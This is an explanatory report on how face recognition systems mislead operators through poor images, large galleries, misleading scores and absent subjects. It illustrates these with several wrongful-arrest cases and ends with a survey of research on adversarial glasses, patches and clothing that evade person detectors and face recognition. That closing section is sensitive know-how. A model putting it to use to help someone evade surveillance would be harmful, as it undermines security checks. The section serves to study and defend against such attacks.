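# How deployed perception systems should warn operators about inputs they cannot handle

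## From camera image to human action: what the system reports and what it leaves out

Face recognition software returns an answer even when the picture is very poor, the person in it is not on file, or someone has dressed to defeat the camera. The people who act on that answer may get no warning.

Face recognition is the automated comparison of face images to decide whether they show the same person. Border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, police use it to identify strangers in surveillance footage, and casinos use it to spot known cheats. It now works very well on good photographs. In April 2025, Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* gave an error rate of 0.07 per cent for the best algorithm on 12 million police mugshots, in a large public benchmark run by NIST, the US standards institute. But mugshots are mostly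 front-facing and evenly lit. Frames from a ceiling camera are a different kind of picture, and we can't infer the error rate on them from the mugshot result.

### The steps from image to action

The *probe image* is the picture of the unknown person that goes into the system. In police work, an officer often picks it. *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (Clare Garvie, 2023), an article for the US association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), describes officers choosing a frame from footage and then editing it. Some edits were only crops, but in other cases officers pasted another person's eyes over closed ones or combined poor images of two different people.

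Software then finds the face in the image and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth sit where the next stage expects them. A neural network converts the aligned face into a *template*, a list of numbers meant to capture what distinguishes this face from others. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) tests four such networks, each of which converts a face image of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers, even if the face is blurred.

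Next the system compares the probe's template with one or more stored templates. Each comparison produces a *similarity score*, a number that measures how close the two templates are. The *gallery* is the set of stored images of known people that a system searches for a match to the probe.

A face recognition system can be set to report candidates in two ways, which *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, contrasts. With a threshold, the system reports only candidates who score at or above a value the system's owner has chosen. Without one, it always gives the detective a fixed number of candidates, say the top eight, whatever their scores. A system with a threshold may also offer a second search at a lower one. In Grother's sketch of the product from Clearview AI, a company that searches faces from the internet, a first pass at 45 returns nothing, and an optional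 second pass at 42 returns two leads.

Finally, the *operator* reads the output and decides what to do, or advises someone else. The action might be opening a gate, stopping a customer or applying for a warrant. The operator may see a face, a rank and a score. The screen might not show how poor the probe was, how many other candidates scored nearly as high, what the threshold was, or whether the person in the probe was likely to be in the gallery.

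### Who acts on the result

In *one-to-one verification*, a person claims an identity and the system checks a live picture of them against one stored picture. A passport gate is a familiar example. The gate opens automatically if the check succeeds, and an officer deals with the travellers it turns away.

In *one-to-many search*, an analyst compares a probe with the whole gallery, then picks one candidate or none. The analyst may give the name to an investigator who never sees the other candidates. According to Garvie's NACDL article, most US agencies treat such a name only as an investigative lead. The Michigan State Police print on their report form, in capitals, that it is not a positive identification. Garvie adds that in many cases the lead has nonetheless been the main or only evidence of identity.

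*Live watchlist matching* is one-to-many search run on people as they walk past a camera. The system compares everyone who passes with a list of wanted or barred people and sends alerts to a nearby guard or police officer, who may have only seconds to decide. Nearly everyone who passes is not on the list, so nearly every search is a *target-absent search*, in which the person in the probe is not in the gallery and every candidate is wrong.

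An auditor cannot tell from the setting alone whether a system runs one-to-one checks or one-to-many searches. NIST's *Facilitation and Access Control* (2021) studied one-to-many search for airport travellers, where an outsider might expect a one-to-one passport check. The auditor should first establish which is in use, because the error calculations depend on it.

### Why a score is not a probability

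Grother compares the scores that several algorithms gave to the same two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 scored the pair at 6803.72, and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 scored it at 0.4118. Both results are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers score that high. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave a score of 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's but was a failed match, because two in every thousand pairs of strangers reach it. A *false match* is a result that links images of two different people. The *false match rate* is the share of stranger pairs at or above a given score, and it is needed to interpret that score.

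A match score becomes misleading when a vendor scales it to look like a percentage. Florida police came to suspect Robert Dillon after a reported "93% match". In the lawsuit over his arrest, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) points out that a 93 per cent score does not mean a 93 per cent chance that the candidate is the suspect. The complaint is one side's case, but it is correct on this point.

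Some vendors offer a better scale. *Comparison Scores*, documentation from the biometrics company Aware, ties each score to a false match rate, so a 6 corresponds to one in a million and a 7 to one in ten million. An operator could learn to read that scale, but the score is still not the probability that two pictures show the same person. That probability also depends on how many faces the system searched and how likely the person was to be among them.

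### What a large gallery does

Every extra face in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to look similar enough. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) sets out the standard model. Let FMR be the false match rate of one comparison at the chosen threshold and N the number of comparisons. A target-absent search comes back empty only if all N of them fall below the threshold, so the chance of at least one false candidate is

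1 − (1 − FMR)^N

and the expected number of false candidates is N × FMR. In small galleries the two figures are almost equal. In large ones they part company, and anyone who quotes the second as a probability ends up with chances above 100 per cent. With a false match rate of one in a million, and one image per person, the model gives:

| Images in the gallery | Expected false candidates per target-absent search | Chance of at least one |
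|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

A search of ten million images for someone who is not among them therefore returns about ten strangers, each with a score high enough to open a passport gate set to the same threshold. Police databases can be larger than that; according to the ACLU, the one shared by Florida police forces held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

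The same threshold can therefore give very different odds that a match is correct. If half of all searches of the ten-million gallery are for people who are in it, and those people always score above the threshold, a hundred searches return about 1,000 strangers and 50 right answers. A candidate above the threshold is then the right person about one time in 21, though a candidate far above it deserves more weight than one barely above it. At a passport gate with the same threshold, where one traveller in a thousand carries a stranger's passport, the gate would wrongly pass about one traveller in a billion. Real impostors choose passports of people they resemble, so the true error rate would be higher, but still far below the 20 in 21 candidates who are wrong in the gallery search.

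Raising the threshold is the usual remedy. To limit false alarms to one in a thousand target-absent searches, a system searching a gallery of ten million needs a false match rate of one in ten billion, and a threshold that strict will also reject some true matches. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came first in the list, but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match, so a human had to decide. Algorithms have improved a good deal since, so the share may well be smaller now.

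A significant minority of search algorithms do not work as N separate comparisons, and NIST notes that some of them keep the false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows, so a buyer needs a test of the search itself to know how such a product behaves. The false match rate also differs between groups of people. In Grother's example, a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the smaller group, one in ten million within the larger, and zero between them. Searching for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery would produce 200 false positives for the smaller group and 8 for the larger.

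Even a short watchlist can produce regular false alarms when many people are checked against it. In Grother's example, a casino compares 10,000 visitors a day with 500 known cheats, at a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of being wrongly matched, so staff get about five false alarms a day.

### Three kinds of input the system cannot handle

An *out-of-distribution input* is unlike the data developers used to train and test a system, so the system's measured accuracy no longer applies. According to Grother, face search will succeed when the algorithm is a recent, leading one, the database holds a picture of the person that is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and picture quality falls within the "capture envelope", his term for limits on pose, lighting, blur, resolution and covering of the face. When one of these conditions fails,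 the operator needs to know which, because the sensible next step depends on it.

Degraded images and images of covered faces do not always score low, so the threshold will not reliably screen them out. Grother shows a comparison of two different people that scored high, although one face measured 32 by 24 pixels and the other 142 by 142. He also reports that misses and false matches both rise as a head turns away from the camera. He advises keeping anomalous images out of the network. The system can warn the operator before it runs any search, and it should advise getting a better picture or doing without.

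A search can also fail with an excellent picture because the person is not in the gallery. The face may be ordinary for the network, but the search differs from the test conditions. IEEE's *Biometric identification* calls a search closed-set when the subject is known to be in the gallery, and Bhatta and colleagues observe that most academic research assumes this. They searched each probe twice, once with the person's other photographs in the gallery and once without, and tested whether a threshold on the top score could tell the two situations apart. It was right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That result covers good-quality probes of African-American men and one way of setting the threshold, and other detection methods do much better. Because a sharper photograph will not help in this case, the system has to warn the operator that everyone on the list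 may be the wrong person.

Other inputs are made to mislead. Grother distinguishes spoofing, in which a person tries to match somebody else, from evasion, in which they try not to match their own earlier record. He also describes morphs, blends of two faces that let two people share one passport. A deceptive image may be sharp, well lit and front-facing, so a useful warning directs the operator to check the person in front of the camera or where the image came from.

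Many systems check image quality by computing a *face image quality score*, which predicts how useful an image will be for recognition. This check addresses only degraded or covered faces. A sharp portrait of someone who is not in the gallery passes, and a good morph may too. These cases can also overlap. Someone with a scarf over their mouth may be disguised or dressed for the weather, and in either case may not be in the gallery.

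### What a warning is supposed to change

Once software has flagged an input, its designers can respond in three ways. In *abstention*, the system withholds its answer and reports that it has done so. Without that notice, an empty list could also mean that the search ran properly and found nobody. *Displayed uncertainty* lets the answer through with a mark of doubt, such as a probability or a caution about the image. A probability is only useful with good *calibration*, which means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove correct. About nine in ten of the answers marked 90 per cent should be right. *Forced escalation* is a rule or interface that blocks action until someone has made a further check, such as a second examiner's comparison.

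All three are partly defences against *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. Grother treats the algorithm and the human reviewer as a single system, and his reasoning shows why the bias matters. When a search returns a fixed number of candidates and the person is not in the gallery, the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100 per cent, so avoiding a false match depends on the reviewer being willing to reject the whole list. The ACLU argues that a precise-looking score makes this harder by lending the result an "unwarranted aura of scientific certainty", but this is a plaintiff's claim and has to be tested against experiments.

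Those experiments often borrow two measures from signal detection theory, a psychological account of decisions under uncertainty. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells cases apart. *Criterion* is how ready the person is to say "match". Suppose an operator compares 200 pairs of faces, of which 100 show the same person and 100 do not. Working alone, the operator says "match" to 80 of the true pairs and 20 of the false ones. Then the software labels every pair a likely match, and on 200 similar pairs the operator says "match" to 92 of the true ones and 39 of the false ones. The usual formulas are

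sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity is 1.68 both times. The criterion falls from 0 to −0.56. This operator tells faces apart exactly as well as before and has merely become readier to say yes, at the cost of nearly twice as many false matches.

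A warning that made the operator more cautious about everything could undo that shift, but the operator would also lose the extra true matches. To raise sensitivity, the warning has to help the operator separate true pairs from false ones, either by appearing mainly when the machine is wrong or by prompting a better look at the faces. If the operator then said "match" to 90 true pairs and 10 false ones, sensitivity would rise to 2.56 and the criterion would return to 0. Counting only false matches in an experiment would not distinguish greater caution from higher sensitivity, since both reduce the count.

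## Poor and partly covered faces in real deployments

In the Florida case of Robert Dillon, the man in the "93% match" case, a poor picture passed through every stage from camera to arrest. Most of what follows comes from the amended complaint that the ACLU filed for Dillon in July 2026, so it is one side's account. Many of its claims about the image are made "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. Those claims appear here as allegations.

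### Robert Dillon and the photographs of a screen

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer viewed the surveillance footage the next morning and attached two photographs from his mobile phone to his report. The photographs were allegedly of a computer screen showing the footage, and police used them for the face search instead of exporting a frame from the video. Photographing a screen adds glare, shifts the colours and loses detail. In the footage, the man's face was already low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator that the man was a regular customer, so footage of earlier visits might have contained a better image. The ACLU alleges that the investigator never looked for one.

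In late November the investigator sent the pictures to nearby agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search and replied by email on 15 December. According to the investigator's notes, the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". The email allegedly left out the number and scores of the other candidates, the picture's poor quality, and the usual caution that a result is only a lead. The sergeant also allegedly did not check the picture's quality before searching. If these allegations are true, the investigator received nothing to help him judge the 93% figure.

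The investigator phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon, a commercial crabber, lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He recalls the investigator answering that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced. The investigator compared the faces himself, but only after the software had identified Dillon as a match. He allegedly left the call out of the case file.

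In January 2024 another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was 100 per cent sure. The ACLU argues that her choice merely repeated the software's error. This reasoning is sound even if everyone acted in good faith, because a face search picks out people who look like the person in the probe image. Police then choose the other faces in the lineup for their likeness to the candidate, so the candidate is likely to look the most like the man the witness remembers, whether or not he is guilty. The manager had seen the man several times, but more than two months had passed, which may have made it harder for her to notice a lookalike.

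Two days after the lineup, a search of licence plate readers found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. This did not clear him, since he could have travelled another way, but it counted in his favour. The investigator included the "93% match" in the warrant application but left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance, the manager's remark about a regular customer and the state of the picture. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at his home on 26 August. He spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October.

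Nobody has shown that the poor picture caused the error. The complaint does not identify the man in the footage, so we can't tell whether the gallery contained him. If it did not, even a search with a perfect frame would have returned only other people, and Dillon could have been one of them. Someone could learn more by exporting the original video and running the search again. If Dillon ranked much lower, image quality would become the more likely explanation.

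It is even somewhat unclear which software ran the search. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification* says the original complaint alleged that the search went through FACES, the database that the Pinellas County sheriff runs for police across Florida. That complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (June 2026), named the sheriff as a defendant. The July version drops him and refers only to "an FRT database" (FRT stands for facial recognition technology). To avoid this kind of uncertainty, an auditor should require the system to keep the exact probe file, the software version and the full candidate list for every search.

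### Warnings that did not reach the investigator

The Pinellas sheriff's office blames the user and called the case "a people problem". It told Hipos and Yu (2026), in *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology*, that results "are never 'matches'", that its training makes this clear, and that any officer who treated a result as grounds for arrest is solely liable. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* adds that Jacksonville Beach police had signed an agreement to send officers for training before they used the system.

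There is little dispute about the rule itself. The Jacksonville Beach police have a written order describing results as "strictly investigative leads", and Jacksonville's sheriff has said he would probably throw out an officer who offered him a hit as probable cause. But the agreement covers officers who use the system, and this investigator had only received an email from someone who had used it. The ACLU says the written order also gives no guidance on judging a probe image. The office may be right that its training was clear, but the investigator may still have had no warning in front of him when he read "93% match".

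The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office allegedly made much the same mistake again. In March 2026 police arrested Jalil Richardson over a car theft after the office reported an "85% match" and the victim picked him from a lineup. Richardson had been at work in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case.

An earlier case from the same office went wrong at a different stage. In 2015, its detectives ran a poor photograph through FACES while looking for a man who had sold (or, according to the complaint, bought) $50 worth of crack cocaine.

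Although the software indicated low confidence in its result, an analyst sent officers the photo and criminal record of one candidate, Willie Lynch, and told them he was the likely culprit. She later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives admitted that they never received photos of the other candidates.

A jury convicted Lynch, who maintained that the software had picked the wrong man. The courts denied him the records he wanted to test the match, so it has not been proven false, and the effect of the poor photograph is unknown. The case does show that a low-confidence signal can reach an analyst without being passed on.

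### What covering or degrading a face does to algorithms

A bad picture can cause a false match or a *false non-match*, in which the algorithm fails to link two pictures of the same person. A covered mouth may not affect these two errors in the same way as a blurred frame.

In July 2020, NIST published tests of 89 algorithms written before Covid-19, using masks drawn digitally onto one photograph of each pair. The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3 per cent of genuine pairs without masks and about 5 per cent with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20 to 50 per cent of masked pairs. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more of these failures. False matches stayed level or fell slightly, so at a gate with a fixed threshold, a mask mainly caused the software to reject the right person.

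In a follow-up published in late 2020, NIST found that false match rates for most algorithms were 10 to 100 times higher when the stored photograph was masked as well as the new one. This is plausibly because masks make two strangers look more alike and hide features that would tell them apart. NIST also found that some developers had already cut their errors on masked faces by as much as a factor of ten. These results are for 2020 software, so a buyer should ask for a masked-face test of the version on sale.

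In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues degraded probe images and searched them against good-quality galleries. They found that more blur, or fewer pixels across the face, could significantly raise the rate of false identifications. This test is closer to police work than the mask tests, because police usually compare a surveillance frame with a mugshot or licence photo. Grother reported that a turned head raises both kinds of error.

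The way a system reports candidates can also turn a failure to recognise someone on file into a false match. Suppose a scarf drops the right person from first place to fortieth. A system with a score threshold may return nobody, but one that always returns eight faces will return eight strangers. The detective cannot see that the right person ranked fortieth, and may mistake one of the strangers for that person.

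Resolution is easier to check than most of these defects. According to US forensic guidance quoted by the ACLU, current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and the lower end is suitable only under ideal conditions. The face in Grother's example is 32 by 24 pixels, too small to reach that range. The ACLU alleges that the Dillon probe also fell short of accepted standards, but its complaint gives no pixel count.

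### Alvi Choudhury and an old custody photograph

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton, England. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that software had matched him with CCTV footage of a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Police held him for almost ten hours.

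None of the published accounts describes the CCTV image as blurred, covered or badly lit, and none gives a score. The known weakness is the age of the stored custody photo. Choudhury's solicitor points out in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould) that it was more than four years old. Choudhury, who has a beard, said that the man in the footage was clean-shaven and looked about 18. An officer comparing the footage with the old photo may have seen a much smaller age gap than was obvious in person. That could help explain why, by Choudhury's account, the officers who came to interview him knew he was the wrong man.

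The police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but said publicly that it rested on officers' own visual assessment. White's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing* also includes a statement that the technology "did not determine the arrest". Both explanations can be true. The software may have returned a lookalike, and the officers may then have judged him a match. But they would have had no reason to examine Choudhury's face without the search.

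There is good evidence that the algorithm UK police use produces more false positives for some groups than for others. *Automated facial recognition software*, a note from Doughty Street Chambers, gives results that the National Physical Laboratory published in December 2025. The false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for black subjects. For black women it was 9.9 per cent, against 0.4 per cent for black men. These figures apply to certain settings, but if these rates held in use, about one in 25 searches for an Asian person who was not in the database would produce a false candidate, compared with one in 2,500 for a white person.

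Gould cites a similar gap by age, with a false positive rate of 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those aged 41 to 76. So a false match was more likely in a search for a young Asian man than in one for an older white man, and a sharper camera might not have prevented the error. The group figures cannot show what caused this match, but they give buyers a reason to test warnings separately by group, because a check on image quality alone could pass a clear picture of someone from a group with a high false positive rate.

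### Angela Lipps and the wrong picture

The probe image in the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, may have been clear, because police in West Fargo, North Dakota, searched the photograph on a fake ID instead of a frame from the surveillance footage. Their case was similar to one in neighbouring Fargo, in which a woman had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks around the city. A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) reports that the West Fargo police used Clearview AI.

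West Fargo's police chief said the software found a "potential suspect with similar features", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). That wording is more cautious than "93% match", but it did not correct a misunderstanding about the source of the picture. Fargo's chief, Dave Zibolski, later admitted that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had searched the surveillance photos as well as the photo on a fake ID. The person carrying a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it, as he pointed out in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

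Lipps became a suspect after a Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with her social media and driving licence photos. She alleges in her lawsuit that she and the woman in the video differed in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). US marshals arrested her in July 2025. She spent more than five months in custody, part of it in Tennessee while authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that the Fargo detective did not know Lipps was in North Dakota until five weeks after her first court appearance there.

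Prosecutors dropped the charges after Lipps and her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee, but kept the option of refiling them. Lipps is suing for $10 million, and Fargo denies her allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, as Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December.

There is no evidence that poor image quality caused this error, and it isn't clear that the software made a mistake. If the fraudster had put a picture of Lipps on the card, the software matched the picture correctly, and the mistake was to assume that the card showed the person using it. If the card showed somebody else, the software also made a false match. The quality score could have been high in either case. A useful warning would have been a note that the probe image came from an ID card and that nobody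 had searched the footage.

Fargo has since changed its rules. Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (25 March 2026) requires officers to submit all probe images from an incident and bars them from using searches by other independent police agencies. Officers must record who ran a search and how many leads it produced, but not which image produced each lead. The policy sets no minimum image quality. Submitting every image makes it less likely that an ID photo will be the only image searched, but a detective could still confuse a lead from the ID photo with one from the camera image.

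Some officers have knowingly substituted one person's picture for another's. Clare Garvie's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) describes a case in which New York detectives had a pixelated image of a man stealing beer from a shop, and a search with it produced no useful match. One detective thought the man looked like Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a clear photograph of Harrelson, chose someone from the results and arrested him. A system that withholds answers on poor images will need some control over what officers submit next.

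### Phones in the hands of immigration officers

US immigration officers now photograph people in the street and search for their faces using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of its AI systems lists the app as in use at Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement since May 2025. Unlike a detective working from old footage, an officer with a phone can take a second picture. But the person may be moving, looking down or unwilling to be photographed, and the officer may be deciding on the spot whether to detain them.

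An immigration agent testified in federal court in Oregon that he had photographed a handcuffed woman who was looking down, after moving her to get her face into view. Two photographs of her brought up two different identities. The agent also testified that the face recognition app gave no indication of confidence in a match, which left him to compare the features himself. At least one of the two identities must have been wrong, but the testimony does not establish whether pose, the gallery or something else was responsible. To measure how often such errors happen, the agencies would have to record what share of field searches returned the wrong person, and how many of those photographs were poor.

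### Why known wrongful arrests do not give an error rate

As of July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. Dividing 15 by the number of police searches would not give an error rate, because most searches do not end in an arrest and nobody has a complete count of wrongful arrests.

Cases can take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and the press first reported the arrest in April 2026. An ACLU lawyer, Nate Freed Wessler, told A&E that he thought the known cases were a massive undercount, because police often do not tell defence lawyers or judges that they used the technology. Wessler campaigns against police use of the technology, but his reason is a good one, because a defendant who never learns of the search cannot report it as the cause. Even the names of the known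 cases have to be gathered from more than one source. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* includes Jason Killinger, arrested in Reno in 2023, whom the Dillon complaint does not mention.

The cases that come to light are also unusual because the accused had strong evidence that they were far away. Dillon lived 300 miles from the crime, Richardson was 400 miles away at work, and Lipps had bank records from another state. Someone who lives near the crime scene and spent that evening alone would find it much harder to prove the software wrong. They might plead guilty or lose at trial, and never appear on a list of known errors.

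We also cannot tell from these cases how much poor images add to the risk. Suppose all 15 searches had used poor pictures. If 90 per cent of ordinary police searches also used poor pictures, we would expect about 13 or 14 of 15 errors to involve them even if quality made no difference. To measure the effect, an agency would need a sample of all its searches, with a record of each probe image's quality and the true identity of the person in it. It would also need to count the people the software missed, who have no reason to sue. Known wrongful arrests include none of those misses, although missed matches were the main effect of masks in NIST's first tests.

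## Clothing and accessories designed to mislead recognition

People can also defeat recognition on purpose. Researchers have used printed patterns on glasses, clothing and cardboard to hide people from cameras or change the name that software reports. They call these patterns *adversarial*, meaning designed to make software fail.

### Hiding a person and disguising a face

Some patterns target a *person detector*, software that looks for human figures in an image and draws a box around each one. A security system may use one to raise an alarm when somebody enters a closed building. Other patterns target face recognition.

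When a pattern defeats face recognition, the system usually still finds a face and reports a result, such as no match, a weak candidate or the wrong name, and it can attach a warning to that result. If the pattern instead defeats a person detector, the system draws no box, runs no search and produces no score, so it has no result to attach a warning to.

Clothing or accessories that defeat person detection may not defeat face recognition, and vice versa. A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector, for example, may make no difference at a passport gate, where the software searches directly for a face. Face recognition can also return no result if it fails to find the face. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) tried to edit 20 photographs so that the most widely used face detector of the time would miss the face. They succeeded with 19, but did not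 test the method on real faces.

### How a printed pattern changes the output

A neural network calculates its score from the colours of the pixels. During training, developers adjust the calculation until pictures of people score high and pictures without people score low. This leaves the network's response to very unusual patterns largely untested. Some patterns lower the score sharply, although a human observer sees only a person in a brightly patterned shirt.

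Someone with a copy of the network can search for such a pattern by calculating which colour changes would lower the score. Because cloth creases and light changes, designers look for a pattern that works across many simulated conditions. Without a copy, they can develop the pattern on similar networks and hope that it also works on the target, an effect researchers call *transfer*.

The effect depends on the patch's pattern, not just on covering part of the body. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) digitally added patches to photographs of people and ran the person detector YOLOv2 on them. Of the people it had found without a patch, the detector still found 87 per cent when the patch was random noise, but only 26 per cent when the patch was designed to fool it.

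### The early physical experiments

Three members of the 2016 team also wore glasses with printed frames in front of a real camera. They stood at a fixed distance, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression. They had full knowledge of the two networks they attacked, one of which chose among 10 known people and the other among 143. When they aimed only to avoid recognition, the glasses worked in 80 to 100 per cent of images. For one wearer, the normal frames never worked against one of the networks, and he needed larger ones to reach 80 per cent.

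When the wearers tried to pass as a particular person, success rates ranged from 16 to 100 per cent. Requiring a minimum confidence level, as a working system would, cut two of the six rates to zero but made no difference to the most successful attempts. One network misidentified a member of the team as the actor John Malkovich in every image, with an average confidence of 99 per cent, so showing that number to an operator would have made the error more convincing.

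*Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) describes a later experiment, also small, with printed glasses. In the least successful attempt, the software gave the wrong identity in 81 per cent of video frames.

There was less evidence that the first printed patch against person detectors worked. Thys and his co-authors filmed people holding the patch on a board about 40 centimetres square. They judged that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but gave no success rate. The patch worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design from the one it was made to fool.

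Fooling a detector is harder with a T-shirt than with a board, because the cloth moves with the wearer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) simulated that movement when they designed the pattern in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*. The pattern evaded YOLOv2 in 74 per cent of video frames when they added it digitally, and in 57 per cent when people wore the printed shirt. The figures for Faster R-CNN were 61 and 47 per cent. The earlier patch, printed on a T-shirt, evaded YOLOv2 in 18 per cent of frames.

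The new shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera, but much less well once the wearer had turned 30 degrees. Even in digital tests, a pattern designed for one of the two detectors worked on the other only 10 to 13 per cent of the time.

### Tests on current person detectors

*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of viewing angle by covering whole garments with a pattern. Later designs also cover much of the body. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that its camouflage clothing succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time from most viewing angles.

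Newer detectors can resist old patterns and still fail against new ones. *VFACamou* (2026) compares several attacks on eight detectors. A patch of the 2019 type hid people from YOLOv9, a much later YOLO model, 0.12 per cent of the time. The new pattern hid them 56 per cent of the time, and its success against the other seven detectors ranged from 40 to 96 per cent. Showing that an old garment no longer fools updated software is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe.

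Thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, have the same weakness. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), specially made clothing hid its wearers from the YOLOv9 detector 80 per cent of the time indoors and 77 per cent of the time outdoors. The detector missed people in ordinary clothes 7 to 8 per cent of the time.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, designed clothing to hide people from visible-light and thermal cameras at the same time. They had full access to the detectors. Five volunteers wore the clothing indoors and outdoors, 2 to 15 metres from the cameras and at every angle to them. The table gives the share of people each detector missed.

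| Detector | Designed clothing, simulated | Designed clothing, worn | Ordinary clothing, worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, visible light | 98.8% | 61.2% | 9.4% |
| YOLOv11, thermal | 99.4% | 64.4% | 11.6% |
| Both cameras, combined early in processing | 100% | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| Both cameras, combined midway | 100% | 76.5% | 19.6% |
| Both cameras, combined late | 99.8% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Average success fell from 99.6 per cent in simulation to 71.0 per cent in the physical tests, a bigger drop than in the T-shirt experiment. A near-perfect result in simulation is therefore a poor predictor of how a garment will perform in physical tests.

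The physical rate comes from single images, so it isn't the chance of walking past a camera undetected either. If the wearer had an independent 71 per cent chance of escaping detection in each image, the chance of escaping in ten in a row would be about 3 per cent. Because the angle and lighting often change slowly during a walk, the images are not independent, and the true figure could be much higher. But a system that raises an alarm after one detection should be harder to evade than one that waits for several.

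The clothing's success against detectors it was not designed for varied just as much. In simulation, clothing designed for the detector that combines its cameras' data late in processing evaded another multi-camera detector 97 per cent of the time, but evaded YOLOv11 less than 1 per cent of the time. A single pattern that Zhu and colleagues designed against several detectors together evaded four other detectors 76 to 99 per cent of the time. Keeping secret which detector a system uses may therefore give little protection against a well-resourced designer.

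### Tests on current face recognition

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed stripes and chevrons to paint on faces, and tested three patterns on 20 people in 1,120 photographs. Their simulations exaggerated the effect but mostly ranked the patterns and recognition models in the right order. The patterns worked well against convolutional networks but gave mixed results against transformers, a newer design. In one simulation, a pattern cut the accuracy of the network it was designed for to 0.6 per cent, while another network's accuracy was still 58 per cent.

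*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports better transfer, with a patch developed on one network also fooling a second at a high success rate. The physical test involved only ten people under controlled indoor conditions and did not include a commercial system.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial face recognition camera whose model they did not name. They had no access to its software, so they developed their patterns on three other networks. Five volunteers whom the camera normally recognised held a phone showing a pattern near their mouths. Each volunteer tried five patterns, five times each. Two versions of their new method prevented correct recognition in 48 and 56 per cent of trials, compared with 24 to 28 per cent for three earlier methods. A blank screen or a random pattern did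 not defeat the camera, so the failures were not simply due to the phone covering the mouth.

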